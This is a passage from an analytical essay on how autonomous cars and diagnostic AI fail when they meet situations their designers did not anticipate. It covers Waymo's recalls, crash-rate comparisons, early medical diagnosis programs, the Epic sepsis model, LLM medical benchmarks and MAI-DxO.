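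The delay probably mattered less than the errors before it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. If it had started braking then, the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact speed at about 56 km/h. Decelerating at 7 m/s² instantly would have reduced it to about 28 km/h. At 2.6 seconds, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's limits. The software did not brake then because it predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane.

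The operator was the fallback for all of this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB criticised Uber for cutting the number of operators from two to one, for rarely checking what they did, and for an inadequate safety culture. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance could have served as a simple independent backup, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was being tested. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and allowed the car to brake hard even when that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

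### School buses and hand signals

Waymo owns all of its cars, which drive without a human operator, so it usually handles a recall by updating their software or limiting where they drive. It must still describe each defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. These filings are the main public source on why Waymo's cars fail.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The car came out of a side street and passed in front of the bus, although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. NHTSA opened an investigation.

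According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars try not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo widely released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This change led some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus to calculate wrongly that they were in its way, and they drove on to clear the road. The cars had recognised the bus, so the fault was in their choice of action.

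Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing stopped school buses. The company updated the cars' software between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 cars in December. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault, but it did not give the total number of buses passed. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, alone had documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road.

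The violations continued after the update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. At least one later case, in Austin in January 2026, was instead caused by the remote agent's wrong answer. A count of illegally passed buses therefore combines several faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

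One of the two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026 concerned people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. The published description is short, but it suggests that the car recognised the officer and then stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of view. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. The fault would resemble the one in Tempe, where the software discarded earlier data about the pedestrian's movement.

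### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water was impassable. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down for such water but not stop.

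This was a known unknown. The car's model included flooding, and the car had detected that the lane might be impassable, so a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped. The failure was in how the car responded to that uncertainty. Slowing down is usually a good response because it gives a car time to gather more information. But a camera or lidar detects mainly the surface of the water, so the car may learn little about the depth as it approaches, and driving slowly does not make deep water passable. Slowing down helps here only if the car also has a rule for when to stop.

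Waymo did not explain why the car kept going, and it left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank. The software may have calculated that the water was probably shallow, or that stopping on a fast road was more dangerous than continuing. The recall's restriction to faster roads fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood, which it described as an interim remedy. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and required an amended report.

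### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most persistent problem has been with closed freeway lanes. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp in Phoenix and into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

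In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars had not recognised the closures. It attributed the seven Bay Area entries to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different repairs. Changing a car's priorities would not help it recognise a construction zone, and training it on more pictures of cones would not help if it had recognised the cones but swerved between them to avoid a merging lorry. Waymo did not state how many of the seven cars had each fault.

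Waymo's remedy improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave those zones higher priority. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in one, and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The next day, another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder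 while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The closure was on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the roadblock was on Highway 280 in San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere, having allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, it filed a recall related to closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

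It is unclear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in spring. Wilkins quotes the DMV's complaint about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which could describe either fault in the June recall. Outdated software is an unlikely explanation, because every driverless car had received the remedy by the end of June. The remedy may have worked only for closures like those the engineers had studied. A later release may have undone part of it, much as an update created the school-bus fault. Or the cars may have failed for a new reason, perhaps involving the sixth-generation system, which the November recall covers but the June recall did not.

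If the remedy was too narrow, Waymo needs more varied examples of closures. If a later release undid it, the company needs to repeat its old tests on every new version. If the cause is new, that would support Koopman's suspicion of a long tail, meaning so many rare kinds of failure that fixing the known ones hardly reduces the total.

The reports also don't include the number of freeway closures that Waymo's cars passed correctly. If the cars passed 100,000 between October and 9 November, the 11 incidents amount to about one failure in 9,000 closures, but if they passed only 1,000, the rate is about one in 90. One in 9,000 might be tolerable for a car that also slows down when it makes this mistake, but one in 90 would not be.

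### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents suggest. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported the company's claim that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reported that the analysis covered 271 million driverless miles (437 million km) and that the advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. The data run to June 2026, so they include the spring construction-zone entries but not the autumn ones.

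The basic method multiplies the distance driven by the injury-crash rate of comparable human drivers, then compares the result with the driverless cars' actual number of injury crashes. Waymo's two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over this distance, while its own cars had about 185. Allowing only for chance variation in the number of crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 85%.

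The human benchmark is more uncertain. People do not report every minor crash to the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. They also have to compare similar roads, since a statewide rate would include rural motorways where Waymo doesn't drive. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Still, a moderate error would not reverse the result. If Waymo had estimated the human rate at twice its true value, the reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. The estimate would have to be about five and a half times the true value to eliminate the advantage.

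An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. They had 68% fewer reported crashes, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The study's percentage is lower than Waymo's but does not contradict it, because the study counted reported crashes rather than injury crashes and covered less driving. Results may also differ between cities, and CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin.

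These comparisons include all human drivers, even those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A Waymo spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's cars reduce crashes due to "human impairment, distraction, or error". That benefits the public, but the comparisons do not show how the cars perform against a sober, attentive driver. There is also too little data to conclude much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the distance that Waymo analysed, and a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

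### A good average with a blind spot

A car can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still be dangerous in one particular situation. Suppose a driverless car spends one mile in 10,000 near a freeway closure, and that its injury-crash rate there is 100 times the human rate. Everywhere else, its rate is 17% of the human rate. Its overall rate, relative to human drivers, is then

0.9999 × 0.17 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.18

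This is an 82% reduction, even though near closures the car is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver. If the car drove as well there as elsewhere, the reduction would be 83%. Nobody would notice the problem from the size of the average or its steady improvement.

The risk near closures is unknown. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, apparently without injuring anyone, so those entries don't count as injury crashes. They were near misses at best, and some may have been harmless because no workers were close by. But the conditions for a severe crash were present, and so few entries without an injury are weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 24 harmless entries are still compatible with a 12% chance of injury per entry.

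An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers and other road users on ordinary streets get most of the benefit of fewer crashes, but road workers would bear much of the risk from cars entering construction zones. The DMV, quoted by Rivers, said it banned the cars because they repeatedly entered zones where "construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". It could have made that decision even if it accepted Waymo's overall figures.

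Averages over several years are also slow to reflect a bad update. The school-bus fault was widespread for about two months. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA was investigating the fault, so they covered roughly 17 million miles in those two months, or about 6% of the distance in the later analysis. Even if the faulty release had doubled the injury-crash rate, the overall reduction would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

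### Narrowing the domain or changing the software

Waymo has responded to its failures both by restricting where its cars drive and by changing their software. Neither has a perfect record:

| Problem | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses, autumn 2025 | Software update | Further violations and a new federal inquiry |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Limits on driving by weather and location | No final remedy by 11 May |
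| Phoenix construction zones, April 2026 | Temporary freeway limits, then a better response to closures | Seven entries in the Bay Area in May |
| Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Temporary freeway limits, then new software | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Software update on 6 November | Three entries on 9 November |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | No driverless freeway trips | No final remedy by 30 November |

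A company can narrow its cars' operational design domain quickly. Waymo introduced its flood restrictions on the day of the incident, before anyone had published an explanation. Similarly, a car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But the software updates depended on finding the right cause, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after each of the freeway updates. The table does not prove that the updates failed, because the later incidents may have had other causes and the updates may have prevented many more.

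A restriction works only if the car or the company can tell when it applies. Excluding freeways is simple because they are on the map. To avoid floods, Waymo has to rely on weather data and on knowing which roads tend to flood, but a blocked drain can flood a road that has never flooded before. Waymo can add planned construction closures to its maps, but the maps will not show cones that a crew puts out after a crash.

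Software prevented operators of Uber's test cars from switching on the self-driving system outside a mapped route, but the operators were responsible for not using it in heavy rain or snow. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times, relies even more on its users. By October 2025, 65 deaths had been reported in crashes involving Autopilot. Known causes of such crashes include failure to recognise other vehicles, driver inattention and use outside the operational design domain. The death total does not give a crash rate and is not comparable with Waymo's, but the crashes suggest that a limit offers little protection if drivers can ignore it.

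A narrower domain also does nothing about hazards inside it. The Tempe crash happened on a dry, lit road that Uber had mapped and approved for testing, and the car was within the speed limit Uber had set. Excluding that road would have protected people crossing there, but the software would still have assigned no goal to people crossing other roads away from a crosswalk. Only a software change could fix that. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways moves some of their trips to city streets, which have more pedestrians and can have lane closures too. It is unclear from Waymo's freeway recalls whether the same fault could occur on those streets.

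The two approaches work best together, with a restriction in force until tests show that the new software works. California now requires roughly this. According to Paoletto, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to the freeways, and the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

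By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 passes without an entry to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it passes. Those passes would have to cover many different closures, with the software largely unchanged.

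## Diagnostic systems: diseases and patients the model does not cover

A clinic can't exclude patients with diseases the model doesn't cover the way a company can keep its cars off freeways, because nobody knows who those patients are until they are diagnosed. Diagnostic programs do have one advantage over cars, which is that they can usually request another test before giving a diagnosis. Researchers worked out decades ago how to choose that test.

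### The early programs and their lists

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted suggested in 1959 that probability theory could support medical diagnosis, and many programs did this by 1970. Most of them shared a set of assumptions that Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, calls the simple Bayes model. Exactly one disease on the list is present, and once the disease is known, the findings are independent of one another:

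P(disease k | findings) ∝ P(disease k) × P(finding 1 | disease k) × … × P(finding m | disease k)

For seven diseases and 40 yes/no findings, this takes seven priors and 280 other probabilities. Without the independence assumption, each disease would need about 1.1 trillion probabilities, one for every combination of findings. But if two findings always occur together and each favours a disease by a factor of 5, the assumption makes the program multiply the disease's odds by 25 instead of 5. One group found that such a program became less accurate as it used more findings.

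Tim de Dombal's group at Leeds University developed the best-known of these programs, AAPhelp, to diagnose acute abdominal pain. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates its clinical use to 1971. In a trial published the next year, it was right in about 92% of cases, against 80% for the most senior doctor on the team. It chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, pancreatitis and "non-specific abdominal pain", which meant pain that went away without anyone finding a cause.

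The last diagnosis, "non-specific", was a kind of catch-all. Many past patients had been given it, so the Leeds group could measure how often each finding occurred with it. But most of those patients had recovered on their own. A woman with an ectopic pregnancy, which was not on the list, might fit "non-specific" better than the other six diagnoses and still need surgery within hours.

Internist-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases and could diagnose several in one patient. It scored each disease by how strongly the findings suggested it and how often the disease produced them. After diagnosing one disease, it set aside the findings that disease explained and repeated the process on the rest. The scores were not probabilities, and Heckerman notes that researchers often did not know the assumptions behind such methods.

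Internist-1 later became a commercial product called QMR, and in 1991 Michael Shwe and colleagues rebuilt its knowledge as a probabilistic model, QMR-DT. Any number of its roughly 600 diseases could be present. Each disease i that was present had its own chance q_i of causing a finding, and a "leak" probability ℓ covered causes outside the model:

P(finding absent) = (1 − ℓ) × Π (1 − q_i)

The leak lets a finding occur without a listed disease to explain it, but the model treats these unexplained findings as independent of each other. Suppose a patient has four findings, each with a leak of 5%. One listed disease affects one person in 10,000 and causes each finding half the time. The model assigns a probability of about 55% to that disease and the rest to the four findings occurring together by coincidence. It does not include the possibility that one unlisted disease caused all four, although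 such a disease could be as common as the listed one.

Heckerman, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani and others began building Pathfinder in 1983. The program helped pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases from tissue under a microscope. General pathologists disagreed with specialists on as many as half of these cases. Pathfinder listed more than 60 diseases and about 100 features, and assumed that exactly one of those diseases was present. Heckerman defended this assumption by arguing that two diseases in one patient almost always appear in different nodes or different parts of a node, and that the list was long enough to treat as complete.

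| Program | Diseases on its list | How many at once | Choice of the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPhelp | 7 | One | None; doctors filled in a standard form |
| Internist-1 | About 500 | Several | Rules of thumb |
| Pathfinder | More than 60 | One | Value of information |

A long list of diseases can quickly become incomplete. In Heckerman's demonstration of Pathfinder, a user enters four features of a lymph node, and the program narrows its list to one disease, the early phase of AIDS. American doctors first reported AIDS in 1981, two years before the project began. A list written in 1980 would have left it out, and the same four features would have raised the probability of some other disease.

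Adding a disease also took a lot of work. Pathfinder's later version dropped the assumption that all findings were independent, which at first seemed to require 75,000 probabilities from the expert. Heckerman reduced this to 14,000, still more than 200 for each disease, by reusing judgements across similar diseases.

### Choosing the next test

Pathfinder recommended features to examine by calculating the value of information, which is the expected reduction in loss from seeing a result before deciding:

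VOI = min_a E[L(a)] − E_r[ min_a E[L(a) | r] ]

Here a is a possible diagnosis, L(a) is the loss from giving it, and r is the test result. Heckerman's example of a serious mistake is confusing Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, with mononucleosis, which is benign. Suppose missing Hodgkin's has a loss of 100, treating a mononucleosis patient for cancer has a loss of 30, and the probability of Hodgkin's is 20%. The expected loss is then 20 for diagnosing mononucleosis and 24 for diagnosing Hodgkin's, so without more information mononucleosis is the better diagnosis.

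Suppose a stain is positive in 90% of Hodgkin's cases and 10% of mononucleosis cases. The pathologist would diagnose Hodgkin's after a positive result and mononucleosis after a negative one. The expected loss falls from 20 to 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.4, so the stain is worth 15.6. Pathfinder subtracted a penalty for each observation's expense, delay and tedium, and displayed the observations with the highest net value.

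*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) points out that a program should consider every possible sequence of tests. This takes too much computation, so Pathfinder and an earlier heart-failure program looked only one test ahead and could stop testing too soon. If the probability of Hodgkin's is 5% and a weaker stain is positive in 80% of Hodgkin's cases and 20% of the others, one positive result raises the probability to 17%. With these losses, the diagnosis changes only above 23%, so a single stain has no value. Two such independent stains are worth about 2 together, because two positive results raise the probability to 46%.

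A more serious limit is that the value-of-information calculation covers only listed diseases. Suppose a program's list omits tuberculosis, and a tuberculosis culture would be negative under every disease on the list. The program predicts a negative result whatever the patient has, so it assigns the culture a value of zero and never recommends it. Value of information is a good guide to known unknowns, but it undervalues the tests most likely to reveal that the list is incomplete.

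When more than one disease remained possible, Heckerman had Pathfinder give probabilities and leave the final diagnosis to the pathologist. He had found that the program's diagnoses depended somewhat on the losses he assumed, and patients differ in what they fear most. Its recommendations for further tests hardly depended on those losses.

### Diseases absent from training

A program that learns from photographs doesn't need an expert's 14,000 probabilities, but it needs enough examples of each disease. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) examines the diseases that have too few. The data were 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, photographed with ordinary digital cameras. Only 26 skin conditions had at least 100 cases each. Another 199 had fewer, some only one. In the larger collection from which the data came, about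 one case in five was something other than the 26 common conditions.

Roy and colleagues divided the 199 rare conditions among training, validation and test sets, with no condition in more than one set, so that they could test the network on rare conditions it had not seen in training. They gave each of the 68 rare conditions in the training set its own output instead of grouping them into one "other" class. The anomaly score was the sum of these 68 probabilities. They also added a term to the training loss that was lower when the network placed a case in the correct group, common or rare, even if it predicted the wrong condition within that group.

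| Method | AUROC | Common conditions wrongly flagged when 95% of unseen ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 90.4% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.721 | 81.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% |
| One "other" class | 0.756 | 72.3% |
| Separate rare classes and extra term | 0.794 | 65.9% |
| Ensemble of five varied networks | 0.830 | 61.4% |

Even the best of these, the ensemble, would be hard to use. Of 1,000 patients, about 200 would have rare conditions. The ensemble would flag 190 of them, along with 491 of the 800 patients with common conditions. A dermatologist would have to see 681 people, and ten of the 319 left to the program would have a condition missing from its training data.

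Roy and colleagues note that the test was harder than clinical use in one respect, because the network would have been trained on some of the rare conditions seen in a real clinic. Detection kept improving, without levelling off, as they added rare conditions to the training set. But the extra term needed careful tuning. At ten times the best weight, accuracy on the common conditions fell from 74% to about 51%.

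The Mahalanobis distance did worst, partly because it requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has more than 260,000 entries for 512 features, and some conditions had only about 100 cases. Larger networks with broader training have since improved the detection of unfamiliar photographs in general, so these figures mainly show how hard the problem was in 2021.

### Patients and hospitals unlike the training data

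A program can also fail on a disease it was built to detect if the patients or equipment have changed. The best-known case involved sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that warned when a patient might be developing sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

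Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and was right in only 12% of them. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Differences between patients don't explain the whole gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Still, a hospital can't assume that a developer's figure will apply to its own patients. A later study found that the model's performance varied considerably even among nine hospitals in the same network.

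The COVID-19 pandemic combined both problems. Wong and others counted the model's alerts in 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after COVID-19 patients began to arrive. The number of patients fell by 35% because the hospitals had postponed ordinary care, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020.

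The model had no category for COVID-19, but it could still give a yes/no answer about the condition it was designed to detect. The new disease changed patients' temperatures, breathing and blood tests, and the model treated those changes as signs of that condition. This was visible in the number of alerts only because so many patients had COVID-19.

### Removing the right answer

Language models have no fixed list of diagnoses, but a multiple-choice exam gives them one. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested what happens when the correct answer is missing from that list. They replaced the correct answer in questions from a standard medical set with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

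A model should reject each wrong answer and choose the new answer if it reasons from the symptoms, but it will choose a wrong disease if it picks the most familiar match. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from about 80% to 42%, while that of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, fell by only about 9 percentage points.

"None of the other answers" was correct in every altered question, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100%. A fair test would mix these questions with others in which that answer is wrong. The questions also listed the option explicitly, whereas a real patient's case includes no reminder that the obvious diagnoses may all be wrong.

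*Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning* (Maxime Griot and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in a setting closer to an open world. Some questions were about an invented organ, and others lacked information needed to answer them. Every question included "I don't know or cannot answer" as a choice. The models hardly ever chose it when they should have, even those that did well on ordinary medical questions.

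Much stronger models have replaced all of these. On Bedi and colleagues' test, scores fell less for the models that reasoned at length, which suggests that newer models would do better on it. It is less clear that they would do better on Griot and colleagues' test. Medical knowledge helps a model reject the four wrong diagnoses in Bedi and colleagues' questions, but to recognise an unanswerable question a model must be able to give no diagnosis, which earns no credit in ordinary examinations.

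### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, like Pathfinder, chooses questions and tests one at a time, but it uses a language model instead of a table of probabilities. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which one model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. All five roles use the same weights, so they can share a blind spot.

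The benchmark used 304 consecutive case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses cases for their difficulty. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. The program or doctor could then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, had the full case report and revealed only the information requested. A third model judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

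Unlike a search through a fixed list, the panel can find a cause that no designer listed in advance, as one case shows. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the panel, pursued an antibiotic as the possible cause, ordered tests including a brain scan, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis at a cost of $795.

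Such savings were the panel's main contribution when it used o3. Without a budget limit, the panel was right in 81.9% of cases at an average cost of $4,735, while o3 alone was right in 78.6% at $7,850. The panel improved accuracy more when it used weaker models.

*Science* published a larger study on 22 October 2026. The study added 325 records of patients admitted through an emergency department, whose illnesses were more typical, according to ICT&amp;health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

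| | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% with reference materials |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Physicians working without textbooks or online references got only 22% of the hard cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). They were generalists working alone, who would normally send such patients to specialists. Still, the large advantage on the emergency cases matters more for everyday medicine. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a similar result from another 2026 *Science* paper: OpenAI's o1, already an old model by then, outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases.

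These results are good news for unlisted conditions, within limits. A skin classifier with 26 outputs can't name the other 199 conditions in Roy and colleagues' data, but a language model was probably trained on text about most of them. Its coverage is limited by what doctors have written about rather than by which conditions a developer had enough pictures of. Memory of the published cases can't explain the result, because in the 2025 study MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

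The new cases still involve known diseases, however, because every case in the benchmark has a published diagnosis. The simulation also depends on knowing that diagnosis. When a player ordered a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper invented a result to fit the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses and found none that gave away the diagnosis, so this method works well for known diseases. It could not work for a disease that medicine has not described, because nobody knows what the test results would look like.

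The rules also give no credit for doubt. A case ends when the player commits to a diagnosis, so a program that correctly concluded that it did not know the disease would score the same as one that confidently named the wrong cancer. With 83.2% accuracy, MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 hard cases wrong. It would matter a great deal to a clinic whether the program had been unsure about those cases.

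Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that the 2025 version had no healthy patients and none with harmless complaints, so they could not measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tired patients have a serious disease. A program that finds eight of them, but wrongly names a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, raises about 50 false alarms. It would score 80% on a benchmark that included only the sick patients. The emergency records in the new study are more ordinary, but they cover only patients ill enough for a hospital to admit.

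Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. The study would include patients whose diagnosis nobody knows at the start, and perhaps some whose diagnosis remains unknown. EconoTimes reported no starting date.

### Passing cases to clinicians

A program that can't identify a disease can still help by passing the case to a doctor who might recognize it. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues presented in 2023, learns when to do this for an existing diagnostic program without changing it. It needs only the program's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past patients. It uses these to work out which scores the program has been more reliable at than the doctors. On British mammograms, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing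 more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by two thirds.

Those figures come from old records, so no patient's care depended on them. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related idea on more than 100,000 women. Software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, whereas normally two read every mammogram. This method found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. Such cancers are a sign of what the radiologists had missed.

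This is strong evidence that a program can direct doctors' attention well for a common disease with plenty of training data, but much weaker evidence about unusual cases. If the software gives a rare tumour a low score, one radiologist reads the image instead of two. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every image as a safeguard. Letting the software clear low-scoring images alone would save more work but remove that protection.

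A simpler alternative is to show doctors the program's uncertainty and let them decide how much to rely on it. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with professional radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without the program's probabilities. The probabilities changed the radiologists' decisions but did not make them more accurate on average. Decisions improved when the program's predictions were confident but got worse when the predictions were uncertain and the radiologists should have set them aside.

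Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the program's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that it is usually better to give a case either to the program or to a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the program's estimate. That favours deferral over displaying a probability, at least until doctors learn to use such numbers better. But deferral relies more on the program to select which cases go to a radiologist, and it would not pass on those it gets wrong with high confidence.

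### Updating an approved device

When a hospital finds that a program has become less accurate, the developer may not be free to retrain it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic software as a medical device, and a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. This requirement protects patients from careless updates, but it can leave an outdated model in use for months.

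In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. a protocol for making them, covering the new data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and the way users will receive it;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

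If the FDA authorises a plan for future changes along with the device, the developer can make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan's protocol. For example, the maker of a skin classifier might plan to retrain it for new cameras and promise to keep the old version in use unless the new one still finds at least 90% of melanomas in a test set not used for training.

Such a plan suits gradual drift and new equipment, which developers can expect even if they don't know the details. It does not detect the drift, so somebody still has to compare the program's answers with confirmed diagnoses, and a developer may not have access to those diagnoses after selling the program to a hospital. The test set also has to change as the patients do, because a new version could pass on images from 2024 and do badly on the images that prompted the update.

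The plan is least useful for a disease that nobody expected. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and adding a ninth diagnosis to an eight-diagnosis classifier would probably exceed it. A developer writing a plan for a chest X-ray program in 2019 could have included new scanners and new hospitals, but not COVID-19. Adding COVID-19 would have required a new submission or an emergency authorisation, which the FDA granted for some COVID-19 software in 2020.
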